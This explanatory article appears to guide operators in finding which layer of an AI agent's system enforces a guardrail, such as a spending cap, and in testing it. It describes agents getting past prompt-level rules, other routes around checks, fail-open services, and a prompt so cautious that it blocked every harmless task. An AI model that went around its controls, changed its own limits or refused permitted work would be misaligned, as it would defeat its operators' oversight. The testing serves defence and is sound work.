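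A second model might catch the chair order, and a policy service could refuse the fraudster's account number if it isn't on the supplier list. The cap is still needed because the second model will sometimes miss a bad order and the fraudster may get onto the list.

### Strict and fuzzy rules, hard and soft enforcement

In September 2026, Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, proposed a scheme for deciding how to enforce a rule by placing it on two scales. The first runs from strict rules, which have an exact definition, to fuzzy ones, which are open to interpretation. The second runs from hard enforcement, which is deterministic, to soft enforcement, which relies on a model and can fail.

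She recommends hard enforcement for strict rules. For fuzzy rules, soft enforcement may be the best available. The combination to avoid is a strict rule with soft enforcement when a hard mechanism exists, which is her "Pretty Please" region. She also describes a "semi-stochastic" region, for systems that split a complicated instruction into small steps and have a program check the model's work on each one, repeating it if necessary. (She announces five regions but describes four.)

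The scheme determines whether a rule needs a hard mechanism, but not which one. For the purchasing agent, the policy service, the key and the bank's limit are all hard mechanisms. The choice depends on which one has the necessary facts and covers every route to the action. On that basis, six of the company's rules might go to the following layers.

| Rule | Kind | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
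| Spend at most $500 a day | Strict | Venue | The bank counts every payment from the account |
| Never close the account | Strict | Credential | The company can issue a key without that power |
| Get a manager's approval for orders above $200 | Strict | Policy service | The bank has no record of approvals |
| Pay only suppliers on the approved list | Strict | Policy service, or the venue if it supports such lists | The check compares account numbers |
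| Buy only what the employee asked for | Fuzzy | Model wrapper | Someone or something has to interpret the request |
| Look for good value | Fuzzy | Prompt | The rule guides a choice, and an occasional lapse costs little |

Many business rules are strict. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the requirements in three benchmarks covering customer service (including airlines), in-car assistants and medical records. It found that fixed checks could enforce 74% of them, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the arguments of a tool call. But these agents had narrow jobs and unusually clear rules. Of 80 agent benchmarks the paper reviewed, 85% contained no requirement precise enough to verify. A company whose policy says only "don't do anything unsafe" has to define "unsafe" before it can use a hard control.

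### A rule that is partly strict and partly fuzzy

"Get a manager's approval for orders above $200, unless the order is urgent" is harder to place. The amount and the approval are strict, but "urgent" is fuzzy. A developer might write the rule as

allow if amount ≤ 200 or approved or urgent,

and have a model decide whether the order is urgent. This looks like hard enforcement because a program evaluates the condition. But if a supplier's page says "offer ends in ten minutes" and the model marks the order as urgent, the program will allow a payment of any size. The whole rule is then only as reliable as the model's judgment.

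The developer can limit the damage by adding a strict condition that the model can't override:

allow if amount ≤ 500 and (amount ≤ 200 or approved or urgent).

A mistake about urgency can now release at most $500 in one order, and the bank's daily limit stops the agent from repeating it that day. A more cautious version requires approval for every order above $200, urgent or not, and uses the model only to flag suspicious orders below that amount. The model can then block a payment but can't release one. However, an urgent $300 repair has to wait for a manager.

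Baracaldo's scheme gives a clear answer for this rule only if the developer first splits the rule into parts. The position of the fuzzy part matters as much as its presence, because a wrong judgment about that part can release money if it follows "or" but can only hold money back if it follows "and".

Combining several uncertain judgments in one rule can add to the uncertainty. If a model assigns a 90% probability to an order being urgent and 90% to the supplier being genuine, a simple program might treat both as true, even though the chance that both are true could be as low as 80%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes an engine that keeps such probabilities and calculates bounds from them. In the paper's tests, a deterministic engine that discarded the probabilities often lost security, usefulness or both, so a hard mechanism isn't automatically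 the better choice when its inputs are uncertain.

### What fixed limits cost in usefulness

The main argument for soft controls is flexibility. Wang and colleagues note that a user can't list every permission an agent will need before it starts, because new subtasks appear as it works. A model can respond to the situation, whereas a fixed rule may block a sensible action that its author didn't foresee. But Wang and colleagues also argue that a request such as "fix this bug" omits facts about what the user would accept, and that no model, including a second one, can recover facts that nobody has given it. They conclude that people have to express their own intentions through approvals, boundaries and rules.

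Models are also getting better at following rules. Hong and colleagues found that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of customer-service runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a standard set of attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time. At failure rates like these, a hard control prevents few additional incidents, and a company may notice the tasks it blocks more than the incidents it prevents.

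The number of tasks a hard control blocks depends heavily on the kind of work. *Kairos*, which enforces rules at the boundary between the agent and the system, had almost no effect on ordinary tasks, but it had a large effect on the open-ended, less predictable tasks in the *AgentDyn* (2026) benchmark when attacks were present. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, reports a similar drawback for a guard made of fixed text patterns.

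| Control and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| *Kairos*, standard tasks, no attack | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| *Kairos*, open-ended tasks, no attack | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| *Kairos*, open-ended tasks under attack | 55.5% | 37.1% |
| Fixed patterns in *CT0*, tasks under attack | 65.6% | 28.1% |

Both controls stopped attacks. *Kairos* reduced the attack success rate on the open-ended tasks from 37.8% to 1.7%, and the fixed patterns stopped all 64 attacks. But a model-based guard in *CT0* let only two of the 64 succeed and reduced the number of harmless tasks completed from 23 to 22 out of 32. Judging by that small test, which covered only two kinds of attack, many companies would prefer the soft control.

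In other studies, the share of harmless tasks lost to hard controls ranged from nothing noticeable to about a tenth. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine that tracks earlier events, completed about as many of 97 tasks as an agent with no policy. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in interactive use, and *AutoDojo* reports a loss of up to 7 points with Progent, a system of programmable permissions. The gate and sandbox in Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) refused 11.1% of harmless tasks and let 7.7% of attacks succeed. Claude Opus 5, with only a prompt asking it to require approval for dangerous actions, held up 1 of 30 harmless tasks but permitted 53 of 59 attempts to get around the rules. The two sets of cases differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap in security is very large.

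Hong and colleagues found that their fixed checks maintained or improved overall task completion, possibly because a clear refusal leads the agent to try a permitted alternative. Without a refusal, it may finish the task in the wrong way. Their agents handled a limited range of requests with a short list of tools, which makes it easier to write rules that rarely block legitimate work.

Soft controls can also block legitimate work. The prompt in Yin's experiment stopped the agent from completing any of 20 harmless tasks, while the gate allowed all 20. Anyone who chooses a prompt because it seems less restrictive should test it on ordinary work.

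Most of this evidence concerns rules about which actions an agent may take. A spending cap is simpler, and how much it disrupts work depends mainly on how often legitimate spending exceeds it. Suppose the company needs to spend more than $500 on one working day in 20, and more than $1,000 on one in 200. Over 250 working days, a $500 cap would interrupt work on 12 or 13 days and a $1,000 cap on about one, but the higher cap would let the company lose up to $1,000 in a day instead of $500. The company could also keep the $500 cap and have the finance director pay the occasional large bill from another account.

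## How to find out which layer a control sits on

An operator (the company or person who runs an agent) can locate a control by removing or bypassing one layer at a time and checking whether the forbidden action still fails. The six tests that do this all need an action that breaks the rule but does no harm.

To test the purchasing agent, the company could open a separate account with $20 in it and set a $5 daily limit everywhere the real system has the $500 one. The payments would go to another of the company's own accounts, so a $6 payment would break the rule without losing the company any money. The test account needs the same type of key, the same settings and the same software version as the real one, or the results may not carry over.

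The operator should start with a $1 payment, which ought to succeed. If it fails, later refusals may mean only that the key has expired or the account number is wrong.

### Finding the component that refused

In every test, the operator needs to know which component refused the payment. The logs are better evidence than the agent's own explanation, which is unreliable here, as it was in the PocketOS case. The last component with a record of the request is usually the one that stopped it.

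| Last record of the $6 payment | What probably stopped it |
|---|---|
| None, because the model wrote no tool call | The model |
| A tool call in the agent program's log | A wrapper |
| A denial in the policy service's log | The policy service |
| A blocked connection in the firewall's log | A network rule |
| A decline in the bank's log | A limit on the key or the account |

If the bank has no record of the payment, the operator can conclude that the request never reached it only when the bank logs the requests it refuses. The operator can check whether it does by sending a payment larger than the balance and looking for the decline in the bank's records.

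Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a similar standard in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. His team counts a guardrail test as a success only if the action has no outside effect and the team gets a complete record of the block.

### Remove the rule from the prompt

The operator deletes the $5 rule from the system prompt, along with any copies in skill files, stored memories or tool descriptions, and asks the agent to pay $6. If the bank pays, nothing else on that route enforces the limit. If the wrapper, the policy service or the bank blocks the payment, the rule doesn't depend on the prompt. If the model declines without writing a tool call, the test doesn't show whether the other layers enforce the limit.

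Removing a rule from the prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in 13% to 15% of threat episodes when the prompt included the policy and in more than 98% when it didn't. But in 800 trials reported in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), the same model never called a tool named "delete_all_files", so an operator who tested with that tool might conclude that a guardrail was in place when there was none.

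A $5 limit is a better test than a dramatic deletion, because the model has no reason to follow the limit unless instructed to. The operator should also vary the wording of the request. In the deletion experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini called the tool in 96% of trials with a fixed set of prompts and in none with newly written ones, although the policy was permissive both times.

### Send the request from a plain script

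A plain script is a short program with no language model in it. The operator gives it the agent's key and has it send the $6 payment directly to the bank.

If the bank declines, the limit is on the key or the account, and it works regardless of what the model or the company's software does. If the bank pays, the prompt, the wrapper and the policy service restrain only the requests that pass through them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls compliance "voluntary" when the agent calls the policy engine and can skip the call, and "enforced" when every action must pass through the engine before it runs. If the script's payment succeeds, compliance is voluntary for anything that can use the key.

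To find out whether a spending limit applies to the agent's key or to the whole account, the operator can pay $3 with that key and then $3 with another key on the same account. If the limit is at least $3 but less than $6, only an account limit will block the second payment.

The operator can also run the script under the agent's user account without giving it the key. If the script can find the key in a file or in the program's settings, a coding agent can too. If a proxy holds the key, the operator can have the script send the payment to the proxy and check whether the proxy refuses it. A connection timeout suggests a firewall, so the operator can try again from another machine to see what the key allows.

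A script that tried to delete an empty test volume would have shown PocketOS's founder that his domain token could delete storage.

### Try another route to the same effect

The operator lists every way the purchasing agent could cause a payment and tries a $6 payment through each. The list might include the "pay" tool, a supplier's checkout page in the browser tool, a shell command, a second connected service and an email asking a colleague to pay. Assaraf's team also tries disguised commands and attempts that reach the forbidden result in several steps.

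If the bank pays on any route, the control doesn't cover that route. Refusals on every route tested suggest complete mediation but don't prove it, since the operator may have missed a route.

Checks on tool calls miss many violations of this kind. *ActPlane* (2026) tested several types of check on violations designed to evade them. A language model judging each tool call, a set of text patterns and a system that tracks information between tools each detected 34% to 40% of the violations. ActPlane's own system, which enforces rules in the operating system, detected 77.2%.

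### Try to change the limit with the agent's access

The operator tries to raise the test limit from $5 to $6 using only the agent's logins, keys and file permissions. This could mean editing a settings file, calling the policy service's administration interface, creating a new key or opening the bank's settings page in the agent's browser. Lowering the limit isn't an adequate test, because some systems require extra approval only for increases.

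If the agent succeeds in changing the limit, the limit restrains it only as long as the agent doesn't change it. If the attempt fails, the operator notes which component blocked it, as with a blocked payment.

Set-up commands are also worth testing. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, has a wallet for agents with more and less protective modes, and users switch modes by running "mm init" again with a different setting. An agent with command-line access can type the same command, so the operator needs to find out whether the wallet then requires a new login that the agent can't complete.

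### Switch off the checking service

The operator stops the policy service, or blocks the connection to it, and sends both a $1 payment and a $6 payment.

| $1 payment | $6 payment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Refused | The service fails closed |
| Paid | Paid | The service fails open, or the payments never went through it |
| Paid | Refused | Another component also enforces the limit, or the program saved a copy of the rules |

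If both payments go through, the operator can turn the service back on and repeat the $6 payment. A refusal now means the service works but fails open. A slow service or one with missing data can behave differently from a stopped one, so each fault needs its own trial.

Researchers use the same method to measure what a check contributes. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, built an agent that writes investment briefings and must not recommend investments or reveal internal data. When they kept the model but switched off the checks in the code, both kinds of violation reached readers despite the prompt's instructions, whereas none did with the checks on. *AIRGuard* (2026) tested the same security policy in the prompt and in a guard outside the model. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time with no defence, 17% with the policy in the prompt and 4% with the guard, though the guard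 also made the agent somewhat less useful.

Ahn and Kim also broke some of their system's rules on purpose to confirm that the checks would detect it. An operator who has never seen a check reject anything should test it the same way before relying on it.

### Send payments at and just above the limit

The last test shows what the limit counts. Each row of the table starts from a total of zero, so the operator needs to reset the count or wait for a new day between rows.

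| Payments | Correct result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | Paid | The rule says "less than" where the company meant "at most" |
| $5.01 | Refused | The check rounds the amount, or no limit applies |
| $3, then $3 | Second refused | The limit applies to each payment, not to the day |
| $3, then $3 in a new session | Second refused | Each session has its own count |
| $3 and $3 at the same moment | One refused | The service checks the total and updates it in separate steps |

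The simultaneous payments need to be repeated many times. The error appears only when the requests overlap in a particular way, so one correct result is weak evidence that the error can't occur.

Testing single actions isn't enough for rules on combinations of actions either. In an experiment in *ToolGuardian* (2026), a checker without its combination rules still judged individual actions correctly but allowed four forbidden combinations in a set of 20 scenarios. The operator of a system such as FORGE would therefore need to try forbidden sequences of actions too.

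### What documents can and cannot show

Customers often can't test a vendor's system, or may not be allowed to, but they can still read the documentation to find which component refuses the action. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* documentation describes rules that accept or reject a wallet's signing operations, so the check happens where the wallet authorises a payment. MetaMask describes a wallet service that evaluates policies and, when they require it, holds a transaction until the owner approves it by phone or email.

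Calling a control "hard" doesn't show which layer it sits on. Agentic Trading's *Risk Controls* ranks the product's layers, calling the system prompt "weakest, easiest to bypass" and the checks in its execution engine "hard". CrossTrade, a trading software company, recommends a "hard rule for the agent" never to confirm its own trades, but that rule is written in the prompt, so it depends on the model following it.

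Code samples often reveal more than the text around them, especially the lines that load a key. The sample in PolicyLayer's *SDK Overview* reads a wallet's private key into the same program that applies the spending policy. An agent that could read that program's settings could sign payments without applying the policy.

Documentation may also describe exceptions to a control and what happens when the control fails. Option Alpha, an options trading platform, says a position no longer counts toward its limits once the user overrides it manually. If Arcjet's *LangChain agent guard* has an error, its check on tool calls fails closed by default, denying the call, while its screening of incoming text fails open, letting the text through, so a customer who asked only whether the product fails closed could get either answer.

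An error message can show which component blocked a payment if it includes a policy number or a reference that the bank can look up. A reply such as "I'm not able to make that payment" probably came from the model. Even a genuine error message can mislead, because a wrapper may replace the bank's message with its own.

Terms of service mainly establish who bears a loss. CrossTrade's *AI Trading Agents Disclaimer* states that the company is "not your supervisor, your broker, or your risk manager". This warns customers not to expect supervision, but it is weak evidence about whether any particular limit works, because companies with working controls also disclaim liability.

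None of these sources proves what is running in the customer's own installation. The vendor may have changed the software, or the customer may have switched the control off. Many vendors also publish very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented guardrails for 9 of 30 agents, and documented sandboxing or similar isolation for only 9. An undocumented control may still exist, but a customer has no basis for relying on it.

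Cryptography can close part of this gap. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, run the agent and an open-source guardrail in an isolated, hardware-protected part of a computer. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the guardrail program and signs it together with a fingerprint of the user's request and the agent's response. The user checks the first fingerprint against the published code and the second against the messages. In their trials, the method detected every attempt to alter the guardrail, the signed document or the response.

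The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not that its output was correct. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues used, detected only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test data. A developer could also design an agent to fool the guardrail and still present a valid proof.

Three published claims, from CLI Trader, SupraWall and LLMTrader, show how much a careful reader can learn about which layer a control sits on. The companies' pages are used here as examples of wording and don't establish that the products work.

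### CLI Trader's "hard caps"

CLI Trader's *Agent Trading Guardrails* is a skill file, a set of written instructions to "paste into Claude, ChatGPT, or any coding agent". It labels its limits on losses and positions "HARD CAPS" and describes any trade that would exceed one as "BLOCKED", but it names no component that does the blocking. When a user pastes the file into a chat, its text becomes part of the prompt, so the caps are prompt-level instructions.

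CLI Trader's summary page describes the skill as mandatory and says that it "validates" each action. A text file can't validate anything without a model or program to apply it, and this file doesn't specify which one applies the caps. A coding agent could use the file as a specification and write a program that checks every order, which would move the caps into a wrapper. A user can test for this by removing the file and having the agent attempt an oversized order on a practice account.

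The file also recommends some controls that an exchange would enforce, including a key that can't withdraw money and a sub-account that holds only the agent's funds. A person has to set these up. In the worked example, an agent trades on the exchange Binance with a $50,000 sub-account and a daily loss cap of $1,000. If the agent ignores the cap, the sub-account limits the loss to about $50,000, or 50 times the cap, assuming the sub-account can't go into debt.

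The recommended key also permits more than the summary suggests. According to the summary, an agent authorised to trade bitcoin directly "cannot suddenly start trading leveraged perpetual futures". But the "trade-only" key in the file permits both ordinary and futures orders, so the exchange would accept the futures trade. The summary also says a human must confirm every trade beforehand, but the file requires this only in certain cases, such as the agent's first trade or a trade in a new asset.

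### SupraWall's "100%" injection resistance

SupraWall sells a guardrail for agents built with frameworks such as LangChain. Its *AI Agent Guardrails* describes the product as a "shim", a thin layer of code around the framework's tool calls. It lists the shim's injection resistance as 100%, compared with roughly 60% to 80% for prompts, but gives no test for either figure.

In the sample code, the developer's own program wraps the agent, so the interception point is fairly clearly a model wrapper. The rules come from a SupraWall dashboard, and SupraWall's *Python SDK* documentation mentions both local blocking and a cloud service, so a policy service may make some of the decisions.

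"100%" reasonably describes one narrow property of a fixed list of forbidden tools. If the code works and the call reaches it, no wording in a prompt will change the result. But an injected prompt can still lead the agent to misuse a permitted tool. SupraWall's example of a deterministic rule blocks a tool named "database.drop_all", but an agent allowed to use a general "database.execute" tool could delete the same tables unless another rule examines the command.

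A plain script that holds the database password would bypass the shim. SupraWall offers a vault that keeps passwords out of the model's prompt and supplies them when a tool runs. The script test can check whether the agent's program could still read them at that moment.

According to its package page, SupraWall's software kit also defaults to "fail-open" on a network error, which means it lets calls through when it can't reach the service. The company recommends "fail-closed" for production. A customer who keeps the default therefore doesn't have 100% resistance during an outage.

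It is unclear whether SupraWall's LangChain callback can block a tool call. A callback is a function that the framework runs when an event such as a tool call occurs. Arcjet's *Agent guard framework integrations* documentation says that Arcjet's LangChain callbacks can't deny a call, because LangChain ignores the values they return. SupraWall's callback may stop a call in another way, such as by raising an error. SupraWall's guide says that a denial raises an error, but the package page says that it returns text. A developer can check by forbidding a harmless tool and trying to call it.

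SupraWall's *Deterministic Guardrails* explains that a refusal can include the hint "Try a different approach" so that the agent finds a permitted tool for the same goal. Like the similar instruction in Vardanyan's browser agent, this hint could instead lead the agent to a route the rules fail to block, which makes the test of other routes particularly relevant.

### LLMTrader's limits that models "cannot override"

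LLMTrader runs competitions in which language models trade cryptocurrency. Its *Risk & Safety* page says the models trade within limits they "cannot override, disable, or circumvent". These include holding at most 25% of the portfolio in any one asset, leverage of at most three or five times, and a halt after a 10% loss in a session.

LLMTrader's home page places its controls "between the LLM and execution". Its *Trading Constraints* lists the checks before each trade and says that the platform rejects any trade that fails one and gives the model the reason. Chainlink's *LLMTrader* project page describes one program that queries the models and another, an "execution engine", that trades on exchanges. Together, these sources describe checks in LLMTrader's own software, and none mentions a limit at the exchanges. If the models can only propose trades and have no keys or other tools, they plausibly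 can't override the checks.

Some of the controls depend on the model. Users state their preferred borrowing level in the prompt, and the platform rejects only what exceeds its own cap. If a user asks for 2x and the model chooses 5x for bitcoin, the checks LLMTrader describes would allow it. On a position using 25% of the portfolio, a 10% fall in price would cost 12.5% of the portfolio instead of 5%. The platform also requires a stop-loss order on every position, but the user sets its distance in the prompt. LLMTrader doesn't make clear whether its software compares the model's figure with the user's.

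Other claims are stronger than what the mechanism can enforce. According to LLMTrader's *Built-in Controls*, no asset can "ever" exceed 25% of a portfolio, yet the only enforcement it describes is blocking trades. If a $1,000 portfolio has $250 in one coin and the coin doubles, the coin makes up $500 of $1,250, or 40%, without a trade. The ban on "revenge trading" is vaguer, because the platform has to infer revenge trading from patterns, and its stated response is to "flag or block" them.

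It is also unclear whose credential is used to make the trades. LLMTrader says in one place that users approve every transaction. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that its only contact with a user's wallet is a signed message proving ownership, and its *Terms of Service* (2026), labeled a draft, says that users don't control individual trades. If users do keep full control of their wallets, they can presumably trade from them directly, so the claim that no "participant action" can override the limits can apply only to trades through the platform. LLMTrader also allows several entries at once without saying whether they share one set of limits.

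The terms forbid attempts to circumvent risk controls and the use of unofficial scripts, so an outsider would need permission to run most of the tests. With permission, a user could request 6x borrowing on bitcoin on the Sepolia practice network and check which component rejects it. LLMTrader's *Disclaimers & Risk Disclosure* (2026) warns that the controls may use late or inaccurate data and that "no risk control system is infallible".

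### A form for a checkable claim

A guardrail claim can be checked if it covers five points. The right-hand column gives these points for the purchasing agent, assuming the bank offers an account limit.

| Point | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The exact action or amount, and the period | At most $500 in payments per calendar day, New York time |
| Enforcing component | The program or organisation that refuses the action | The bank's payment system |
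| Paths covered | The routes it checks, and any known exceptions | Every payment from the operating account with any key, but not the company credit card |
| Who can change it | The people or accounts with that power, and whether the agent can use their access | Two finance administrators, using a login and phone that the agent can't reach |
| What happens when it fails | The result if the check breaks or lacks data | The bank declines payments until it can read the day's total |

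A vendor could write the example as a claim: "The bank declines any payment that would take the operating account's total above $500 in a calendar day, whichever key the request carries. If the bank can't read the total, it declines all payments. Only two finance administrators can change the limit. The limit doesn't cover the company credit card."

The company can test most of this with small payments, but it can't switch off the bank's payment system to see what happens. For that, it has to rely on the bank's written description, and it should say so when it makes the claim.
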